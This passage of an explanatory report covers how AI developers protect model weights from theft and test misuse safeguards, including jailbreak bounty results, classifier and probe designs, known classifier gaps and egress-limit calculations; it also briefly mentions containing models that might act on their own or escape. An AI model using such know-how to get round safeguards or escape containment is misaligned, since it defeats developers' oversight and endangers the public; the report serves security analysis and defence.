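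In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to build new attacks from zero-day exploits.

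Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, also excluded more insiders. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's version history (2026). The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic used "sophisticated" to mean that someone had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. It called the revision minor, but the size of the change depends on how many employees can request that access.

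Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had prepared the protections because its next models were increasingly likely to need them. So Anthropic narrowed the standard shortly before it first had to meet it. The public documents don't show whether the company could have met the older, broader version.

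In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections even for a model that can help create novel weapons. It recommends SL4 for such a model but will not commit to that unilaterally. For a model that can automate the work of top research teams, it also recommends controls that bind every insider, including a company's chief executive.

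TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" a threat actor and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts that its current models may significantly help such actors, but judges that they fall below the new threshold. Under the old wording, these models might well have been in the category for which the company now recommends SL4.

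Google DeepMind's levels are the easiest to interpret because they refer directly to RAND's scale. They are recommendations for the field, and the lowest, SL2, is surprisingly low. SL2 should protect a model from a lone professional attacker, but RAND doesn't expect it to stop an organized criminal group, which might well want a model that can help with weapons or hacking.

### What people have stolen or leaked

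Weights have leaked, though the best-known cases involved people with legitimate access. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies continued to circulate. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The leaks show how little a developer can do afterwards. They are weaker evidence of how well a company guards weights that it keeps to itself, because both developers had already let copies leave their own systems.

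Documents and know-how are easier to take. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He did this for about a year without any hacking, by pasting text from internal files into a notes application on his laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account.

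In August 2025 xAI sued an engineer, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok models as he prepared to move to OpenAI. The allegation comes from a competitor of OpenAI, but it fits the pattern that the RAND team's experts described.

Hackers have also obtained secrets without obtaining a model. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that someone had broken into an OpenAI messaging forum early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In March 2026, leaked Anthropic documents described Mythos, a model the company had not yet released (Curry, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*). The documents revealed to competitors that the model existed and roughly how good it was, but did not let anyone run it.

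In a third kind of incident, outsiders can use a model but don't get a copy of it. In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a digital key to several models, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's report, Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed the weights. It could end the contractors' access by cancelling the key, but that wouldn't have stopped someone who had the weights.

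Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model improves at high-risk tasks such as hacking. The company expects stealing the weights to become comparatively more attractive as it makes distillation and other routes harder.

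States are interested in what the models can do. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cyber operations over the previous six months in which suspected state-sponsored groups used Claude. The groups used the model as customers, so this is evidence that states have a motive to steal the weights, not that they have stolen them.

This record is probably biased towards clumsy and public leaks. Someone who posts weights on the internet wants attention, but a government that stole them would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Companies don't always disclose security incidents either. The public learned of the OpenAI forum breach more than a year after it happened, and the critic of OpenAI's framework complains that the company has declined to share such incidents. The shortage of confirmed thefts from guarded servers is therefore only weak evidence that the servers are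 secure.

### Whether companies should aim to stop states

Critics argue that the announced targets fall just short of covering the attackers with the most to gain. Anthropic largely concedes this, so the disagreement is about whether the gap is acceptable. According to ai.rud.is, the company said in the August 2026 report that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-day exploits, and that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop them.

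Anthropic's original reason for excluding the strongest attackers was that a model at the ASL-3 level would not make them much more dangerous. For the weapons threshold, this is a decent argument. A state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps people with basic training to make a known weapon. (It could still pass the model to someone who would gain a lot.)

The argument is much weaker for hacking and AI research, where a leading state could put a better model to immediate use. Anthropic's current policy still has no threshold for hacking, yet the company considered the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 serious enough to offer the model by invitation only. The public model, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights with broader filters. Anyone who stole those weights would have the restricted model, and ASL-3 wasn't designed to stop a determined state from stealing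 them.

The companies mainly reply that they can't provide the highest level of security alone. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic had implemented ASL-3 by itself at a reasonable cost, but doubted that it could do the same for higher levels. It also argued that if a careful company paused to build better defences, less careful ones might set the pace.

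At the top two levels for algorithmic secrets, the RAND team would expect a developer to work in isolated facilities, shielded so that nobody outside could pick up signals from the equipment. Staff would go through government-standard vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. Researchers would find it harder to discuss problems with colleagues, which is how a lot of research gets done. Some of these measures may be impossible without government involvement.

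Still, SL5 being out of reach doesn't justify stopping at ASL-3, because SL4 lies between them. Anthropic evidently considers SL4 a sensible target, since it recommends that level to everyone. Long lead times are also a reason to start early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any organization that may eventually need the highest levels to plan now for buildings, vetting and supply chains, even if it won't finish for years. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the "moonshot" security research projects it had promised in February, but they don't yet provide any protection.

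Excluding insiders may be a more urgent problem than excluding states. The RAND team's experts thought that attackers of every class could exploit people, and Ding needed only the access that came with his job. A state that can't break in can also try to recruit an insider. If Anthropic's protections don't cover employees who can reach the systems that process weights, they leave out the people a spy would approach first.

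AI models are also changing who belongs in each class of attacker. RAND measured operations in people, months and dollars when a new attack on a hardened target took a team of specialists, but Astra built its browser attack in little more than a day. Stealing weights would take much more than a browser attack, but Anthropic's 2025 estimate that about ten non-state groups could build new attacks from zero-day exploits may already be too low. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, but Anthropic expects attackers' capabilities to improve faster than its defences mature.

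### What level companies have actually reached

There is little public information about which security levels frontier developers have reached. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on parts of SL4. She noted that no company had stated this publicly. If she was right, most developers were still vulnerable to organized criminals as well as states when she spoke, though they may have improved since.

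The companies publish descriptions of their controls, but these descriptions don't show that the controls work. Anthropic listed ten controls for its weights in the August 2026 report and withheld its caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed list of weaknesses would help a thief.

A company can avoid this problem by letting outsiders attack its systems in private and publishing the findings in general terms. Anthropic did something similar in early 2026, when an employee of METR spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors how Anthropic's staff and models use AI internally. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A comparable test of the security around the weights, with a stated class of attacker and a published result, would be much better evidence than a list of controls.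 Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. According to TNW, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

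## Asset protection: how model weights are kept from being copied

If a model has a trillion parameters and the developer stores each as one byte, the weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No single control stops every kind of theft, so developers combine many of them.

### Where the weights are exposed

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, which read and update them constantly. Anyone who can run their own code on those machines may be able to copy the weights. This includes some researchers and administrators, and it can include an outsider who has tampered with a software library that the training code uses.

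The cluster regularly saves checkpoints to storage, and teams often make more copies for purposes such as safety tests and experiments. RAND points out that good security elsewhere doesn't help if a less secure copy exists, and it advises developers to keep every copy on a small number of monitored systems, even at SL2.

The developer then loads the finished weights onto inference servers, the machines that answer users. These are hard to protect because they hold the weights in memory and must communicate with the outside world. Some may belong to a cloud company, whose staff and equipment need protecting too.

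| Place | What could expose the weights | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Stolen logins, tampered software, unauthorized code | Short access lists, code review, separate networks |
| Storage | Copied files, stolen disks, forgotten copies | Few copies, encryption, approval by two people |
| Inference servers | Break-ins through the public service, dishonest administrators | Confidential computing, restricted access software, limits on outgoing data |
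| Staff accounts and laptops | Phishing, malware, bribery, coercion | Physical security keys, approved software only, insider-risk programmes |

Anthropic requires engineers to sign code changes cryptographically, so that nobody can submit a change under someone else's name, and it requires extra reviewers for some sensitive changes. It allows only approved programs to run on staff devices, which it says blocks "less sophisticated malware". An attacker can still exploit a flaw in an approved program, and a reviewer can miss a well-hidden change.

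### People who have access

A thief who can log in as an authorized employee may be able to copy the weights without breaking in. The simplest defense is to authorize fewer employees, but the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many fewer. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer sharply cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

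The more people have access to the weights, the more likely a spy is to compromise at least one of them. Suppose a spy has a 1% chance each year of compromising any given person with access, and that these chances are independent. The chance of compromising at least one person in a year is about 18% if 20 people have access and over 99% if 500 do.

Now suppose that opening the weights requires a second person's approval, and that any two compromised people could work together. The spy's chance falls to about 2% with the list of 20, but only to 96% with the list of 500. Two-person approval is therefore a strong control only when few people have access.

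At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These requirements make a stolen password much less useful and leave the security team fewer sessions to watch. However, a busy colleague may approve a request without much thought. Training jobs and inference servers also read the weights all day without this approval, so an attacker who takes over one of those systems can reach the weights without it.

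Compartmentalization limits what an attacker gains from any one account. A developer can divide its networks and teams so that, for example, a billing engineer cannot reach the checkpoints. An attacker who takes over that engineer's account must then find a second flaw to get further.

Compartmentalization doesn't prevent theft by people who need access to the weights for their work. Insider-risk programmes are meant to address this risk, and can include vetting, training, monitoring and a way for staff to report concerns. RAND includes such a programme from SL3 and adds occasional tests of employees' integrity at SL4. Theft by these insiders is difficult to detect because it can look like their normal work. For example, an engineer who moves checkpoints between clusters every day will set off few alarms by moving one more.

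### Access without the ability to copy

Most people who use a model need only to send it prompts, run tests or start training jobs, and software can let them do this without letting them download the weights. RAND recommends such restricted interfaces from SL3. Their code should offer only simple forms of access and rely on as little outside software as possible, because every extra feature gives an attacker something else to exploit. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software to restrict access and calls for specialized hardware at every external connection.

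Letting people use a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy its weights largely resolves the argument about how many people should have access. If 500 people can use the model but only 15 can copy it, a spy has to compromise one of the 15 or find a flaw in the interface. Some research, such as work that examines or edits the weights directly, will still need fuller access, and each exception creates another way to copy them.

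### Encryption in storage and in use

If a checkpoint is encrypted, a thief who steals the disk or copies the file from a badly configured server cannot use it without the key. Guarding the key is usually easier than guarding a terabyte of weights because the key is so small. However, every system that uses the model needs either the key or another system to decrypt the weights for it, and an attacker who controls one of those systems may be able to read the decrypted weights.

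Backup keys are another weak point, since a thief can steal them too. At SL5, RAND would forbid any alternative way to recover a key. A company that lost its key would then also lose that copy of the model.

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but chips still have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during that computation. According to SecurityWeek's account of the RAND study, the hardware processes decrypted data only inside a heavily protected enclave. Typically, the chip must first prove which program it is running, and the key system releases the key only if that program is approved. A server administrator, including one employed by a cloud company, should then be unable to read the weights from the server's memory.

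RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for production use. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, a 2026 paper, also notes that not all servers have the necessary hardware features. Even on servers that do, a flaw in an approved program can leak the weights from inside the enclave. An attacker may also be able to infer secrets from the hardware's timing or electrical signals. At SL5, RAND would counter this by adding noise and delays and making every answer take the same time to compute.

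### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

All of these controls can fail against a good enough attacker. A limit on outgoing data, also called an egress limit, can still work after they have failed. It relies on weights being very large and most answers to users being small.

The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. The example model has a trillion parameters of eight bits each, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could send all the weights in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, it would take about nine days.

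A thief can compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* argues that this makes this kind of theft considerably easier, since a thief may accept a slightly damaged copy that a paying customer would not. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that the thief shrinks the file to a quarter of its size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file | File at a quarter of the size |
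|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 2 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

The limit only slows a theft, so somebody has to notice it before it finishes. Nine days is plenty of time to do that if the security team investigates strange traffic within an hour, but not if nobody looks for two weeks. The contractor breach at Anthropic in April 2026 went on for about two weeks, which would have been long enough for a thief to finish sending weights at 10 megabits a second.

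The calculation also has to include every way the weights could leave. If five data centres each hold the model and each have a limit of 10 megabits a second, a thief who has broken into all of them can copy a different fifth of the model from each and finish in less than two days. An employee who carries a drive out avoids the network limit, so at SL5 RAND would also prevent approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

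A developer could avoid most of this by disconnecting the machines that hold the weights. It can do that for stored checkpoints, but the machines that run a model for customers must stay connected to send answers. RAND calls for completely isolated storage at SL5 but exempts the copies used to serve customers, and it says more research is needed before a company can meet SL5 while running a public service.

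A token, the unit in which a language model produces text, is about four characters, or 32 bits without compression. A connection of 10 megabits a second can therefore carry about 310,000 tokens a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, that is enough for roughly 6,000 users at once, far too few for a popular chatbot.

A developer can serve the same users under a lower limit on outgoing data if it compresses its model's answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes this because text compresses very well and weights generally don't. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The stronger model would send only very short answers to the weaker model's questions, and the weaker model would write the full reply.

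The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of detailed requirements for the highest security level, also describes keeping systems that transfer a lot of data inside the protected area, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary, and removing a model's reasoning before sending the answer. The standard calls for hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, because an attacker who has taken over the servers could switch off a limit set in software.

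A thief might steal the weights slowly by hiding pieces of them in traffic that looks normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that developers allow outgoing messages only in reply to incoming ones, so that malicious software on the server can't start sending data by itself. The thief then also needs an account to send requests, and identity checks make it harder to get one anonymously. The paper combines this rule with verification of the model's outputs, which gives the developer a chance of spotting answers that contain data the model didn't generate.

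RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. Each side could be right about a different limit. A cap of 10 gigabits a second would hinder few users but also few thieves. To be useful, a cap must be low enough that the company can detect a theft before it is complete. How low a company can set the cap depends heavily on whether its customers want text or video.

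### Noticing a theft before it finishes

Logging records who opened which file, from where, and how much data left the building. Security staff, or software that looks for unusual patterns, can then search the records for signs of theft. Intruders often start by deleting these records, so RAND recommends using hardware to protect the logs at SL4.

Anomalies in inference traffic are hard to spot. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* warns that the load on inference servers varies so much that malicious activity could go unnoticed. Honeypots avoid some of this difficulty. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a file with a tempting name that no employee has reason to open, so almost any attempt to open it deserves investigation. But it won't detect a thief who knows exactly where the real weights are, because that thief has no need to open the decoy.

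Attack exercises test all of this together. In a good exercise, skilled outsiders try to reach the weights while the security team tries to catch them. At SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and starting some of the tests with an insider's privileges. At SL4, it recommends that the company also try to steal its own weights, both manually and automatically. A successful attack shows the company what to fix, but a failure shows only that this team failed with this budget, which is weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail too.

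### What companies report having installed

OpenAI's 2023 baseline gave only examples of what hardening might involve, including a short list of people with access, a strict approval process and running the model only in restricted environments. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had said a few weeks earlier that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to its partner Microsoft. It also said that outsiders used its most capable models through an interface that kept the weights under OpenAI's control. The security of the weights therefore depended on Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

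Appendix C.3 of the 2025 framework is much longer. For models with High capability, OpenAI requires several layers of defence, encryption, strictly limited access with more than one form of identification, round-the-clock incident response staff, and regular attack exercises. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. The wording is weaker for access to the models themselves, which "may require additional approvals". The appendix doesn't mention confidential computing or a limit on how much data can leave, two of the measures RAND's experts discussed most. OpenAI may use both, but its published standard doesn't require them.

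Anthropic reported having more than 100 security controls in place when it activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. Many of them, it said, followed established practice at other careful companies. Its limit on outgoing data, which it called preliminary, was more unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limit until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. This implies that the limit was not yet that low, and the company did not publish the figure. It added that it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

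The same report lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to the controls as work still to do. That is normal for a new security programme, but it means a listed control may not apply everywhere. Anthropic also required partners that host its models to provide equivalent protections, including approval by several people and defences against insiders.

OpenAI's most recent changes came with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. The September system card mentioned encryption and stricter access controls for Astra's checkpoints. These steps are sensible, but it is hard to tell how much they changed, because the 2025 standard already required encryption for any High model. OpenAI might have restricted who holds the keys or which systems can use them, but it hasn't said which.

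Outsiders have checked only some of these protections. Anthropic holds security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Outside auditors also reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Their review is useful evidence that qualified people examined the plans, but it doesn't show that the finished controls would stop a thief, and Anthropic did not publish the findings. METR later tested Anthropic's internal monitoring by attacking it, but that is a related system, separate from the controls that protect the weights.

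OpenAI's 2025 framework promises regular checks by third-party auditors and public summaries of the results. However, OpenAI cited no outside assessment when it described Astra's new weight protections in August and September, so for now only its own statements support the claim that Astra's weights are better protected than those of earlier models.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can avoid all of these defences by distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. The new model has different weights, but it may perform much more like the original on the kinds of task the competitor chose.

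A competitor that trains its model on another model's answers usually gets an incomplete copy, whereas someone who steals the weights gets everything the model can do. The competitor can train only on the answers the original model gives customers, so good safeguards against misuse should also keep the most dangerous answers out of the training data. The competitor also needs a reasonable model to start with and the computing power to train it.

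Distillation is much easier to start, though, because anyone with an account can begin. Egress limits do almost nothing to prevent it, because the transcripts are small and look exactly like the servers' normal traffic. If each of the 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attempt had 2,000 words, the collection would be about 120 megabytes, less than one eight-thousandth the size of the example model. Sending it at 10 megabits a second would take about a minute and a half.

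Attempts to copy models seem to be increasing. CNA reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, the company said it was seeing more efforts to misuse AI, including by groups seeking to distill its models. The report contains no figures or group names, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's concern than of the scale of the copying. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in treating distillation as a security problem, because distillation helps its competitors.

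Most of the defences are ones developers already use against other kinds of misuse. Developers can check customers' identities, ban accounts that collect answers systematically, and limit how many requests one account can make. RAND includes such a limit at SL3. A determined group will respond by opening more accounts, so the limit works only if the developer can tell when many accounts belong to the same group. OpenAI's framework suggests testing this by having attackers try to create a certain number of accounts without being detected.

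A developer can also reveal less in each answer. A model's written reasoning is valuable training material because it contains the steps as well as the result, and OpenAI does not show Astra's full chain of thought to outside users. Competitors can still learn from the final answers, because a company that sells a model's answers can't stop every buyer from studying them. As the company catches more large-scale collection, it will also interrupt more honest customers who use the model a lot.

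### What strict security costs in research time

Nearly every control in this section slows researchers down by limiting their freedom to open checkpoints, install software or move data. Among the measures RAND considered for SL4 and SL5, the most controversial were those that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Under RAND's version of SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to an isolated network even to fix an urgent fault in a live service.

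The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests that under such rules, a model inside the protected area could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would then carry out. Researchers would no longer have the best model for the detailed work, where they may want it most.

The reported burden of ASL-3 security is moderate. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range it had expected to need. The company said that its stricter rules for code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helped to review routine changes. It also found that limiting outgoing data forced it to work out what was leaving its systems and why, which made suspicious traffic easier to detect.

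Securing its research environments was much more expensive for OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company wrote in its post of 18 August that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each workload before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

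The company said that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour, one part of the overhead, took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that would leave about 83% of them for the work itself.

Most of this effort went into containing models that might act on their own, and OpenAI did not say how much of the cost came from protecting weights. Containment and weight protection overlap, since an isolated network makes it harder both for a thief to take data out and for a model to escape. The 20% figure covers only monitoring, so it doesn't measure the cost of protecting weights.

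Some of the delay probably came from adding the controls late. Anthropic activated ASL-3 before it had established that Claude Opus 4 needed it, partly to gain time to find and fix problems. OpenAI had to rebuild research systems that were already in use, and it was waiting to run a model on them that it suspected was Critical. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI was defending against a more capable model and a wider range of dangers. But a company that installs strict controls before it needs them can move its experiments gradually, without stopping them first.

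## Deployment restrictions: safeguards against misuse and how they are tested

Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack will usually find it easier to open an account than to steal the weights. A developer that releases a dangerous model therefore needs safeguards that stop such users without making the model useless to everyone else. It also needs evidence that the safeguards still work when people try hard to get around them.

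### What OpenAI has to show before a release

Before a release, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. (For High capability in self-improvement, the framework's table lists only security controls.) This requirement is worded the same way for High and Critical models, although Critical models are more dangerous, and the framework's examples of safeguards are all for High models. OpenAI came closer to describing a standard for Critical models in September 2026. It wrote that Astra's safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets.

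To make its case, OpenAI first lists the plausible ways a user could cause severe harm with the model. For each one, it then has to support at least one of three claims: the model withstands attempts to misuse it (robustness), the company catches misuse in time (usage monitoring), or the users can be trusted (trust-based access).

A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets around a model's safeguards. OpenAI might support the robustness claim by offering rewards for jailbreaks, or by asking experts to attack the model (red-teaming) and recording how much they achieve with given resources. The evidence for monitoring might include the share of harmful requests a monitor detects, how many of its alarms are false, and how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak. For trust-based access, the company can check identities and open the model to wider groups in stages.

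OpenAI needs only one claim for each route to harm, so it can choose whichever suits the case. Monitoring may be enough against a fraudster who needs months of help, but it is a poor defence when a single answer does the damage, because a user who has received a working exploit keeps it after the company closes the account.

The Safeguards Report sets out this argument, from the routes to harm to the risk that remains, and must state any notable limits of the evidence. OpenAI is also supposed to set a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, called an "efficacy threshold". The Safety Advisory Group considers all this alongside the model's capabilities and the risk that other companies' models already create. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different conditions.

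This is an improvement on OpenAI's 2023 plan to repeat its capability tests with the safeguards switched on. A model that refuses plain questions does badly on such tests, so its safeguards would look effective, but someone planning an attack would keep trying after a refusal. OpenAI now calls the old approach "flawed", and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same criticism more harshly.

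### The layers between a request and an answer

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. The layers are broadly the same across developers, but their order varies. For example, a filter may screen a request before it reaches the model.

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can adjust its threshold for refusing. For accounts that look risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Trained refusals fail when an attacker hides the purpose of a request well enough. They also can't separate identically worded requests that differ only in intention, as when a programmer and a burglar both ask how a flaw works.

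The next safeguard is the classifier, usually a smaller model that judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first ones. The team wrote a "constitution" that listed forbidden kinds of content, such as how to buy restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as explanations of school chemistry. They then used a language model to generate thousands of examples of both kinds, used software to translate and rephrase them and add known attacks, and trained the classifiers on the result.

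One classifier screened the user's request. Another checked the answer as the model wrote it, estimating after every token how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the estimate exceeded a set limit, the answer stopped there.

But each classifier saw only one half of the conversation, and attackers found ways to make both halves look harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request.

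They also added a linear probe that checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it, and gives the most weight to the passages that score as most harmful. This weighting keeps the probe from learning to flag the harmless opening of an answer that becomes dangerous later.

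Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, it uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. OpenAI has used classifiers of this kind against cyber misuse since GPT-5.6.

Classifiers can miss content that their training didn't cover, or that an attacker has disguised. The software around them can also fail. During Anthropic's 2025 trial, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. When a classifier correctly flags a request, the developer still has to decide what to do with it. OpenAI can block the request or, according to IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*, pass it to a less capable model.

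Someone may spread a dangerous project over many conversations that each look ordinary. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes automated systems that search for patterns across conversations. When OpenAI released Astra, it gave these systems more context for users it considers high-risk. The systems can still miss a person who divides the work between several accounts or several companies' models. They may also find the pattern only after the model has given most of the answers.

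The last layer is action against the account, which can range from tighter limits to a permanent ban or a report to the police. A banned user still has what they learned and can try to open another account.

OpenAI argues that these gaps matter less than they seem to, because causing severe harm requires a series of steps to succeed and its safeguards put barriers throughout the series. This argument is reasonable for biology, where a novice needs a lot of correct help. It is weaker for cybersecurity, now that Astra can carry out most of the steps itself in response to one request.

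### What Anthropic's tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers in two ways. In the first, they invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer most dangerous questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks matter most because a novice needs reliable answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong.

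The attackers tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 attackers took an active part, and the team estimates that they spent 4,700 hours on the task. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model with no safeguards. The attackers submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. When the team required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful attacker got answers to only six questions across all attempts.

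This prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. The team therefore built a more lenient version to block content about chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model's trained refusals alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Running them increased compute use by 23.7%.

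These results are good, but they come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a version that was too strict to sell, while the commercially usable version was tested only against automated attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues closed most of this gap in 2026 by having people attack four successive designs. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

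| Design | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

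The final design saves money because the probe checks every exchange and sends only about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system gives the two scores almost equal weight. If the first design cost about as much to run as the one from 2025, the final design would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

The saving is much better established than the gain in security. At the first design's failure rate, attackers would have found three or four serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between rounds, and the designs guarded different models.

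False refusals also fell less than the 2025 figure suggests. The paper compares its 0.05% rate with the earlier 0.38%, but its own version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools. A determined group could presumably do the same, so how long a system withstands attack depends on who is attacking it.

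Attackers who succeed in jailbreaking a model may also get worse answers from it. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Since the loss of accuracy varies between jailbreaks, someone may find one that reduces it less.

### How much better Astra refuses

On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests they did not refuse fell by about four-fifths, from 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with Astra.

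According to its system card, OpenAI's fixed sets of jailbreak tests use attacks written by other AI models. The company runs them on the main model with the classifiers switched off. Half of the attacks come from a model that OpenAI did not use to produce training data, so Astra can't have done well on them just by remembering similar examples. But the attacks were designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models' low scores are unsurprising, and some of Astra's lead probably comes from this choice of attacks.

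OpenAI also ran a harder test, closer to a real attack, in which the attacker reads each reply and changes its approach. Astra passes only if it resists every attempt. It again did better than earlier models.

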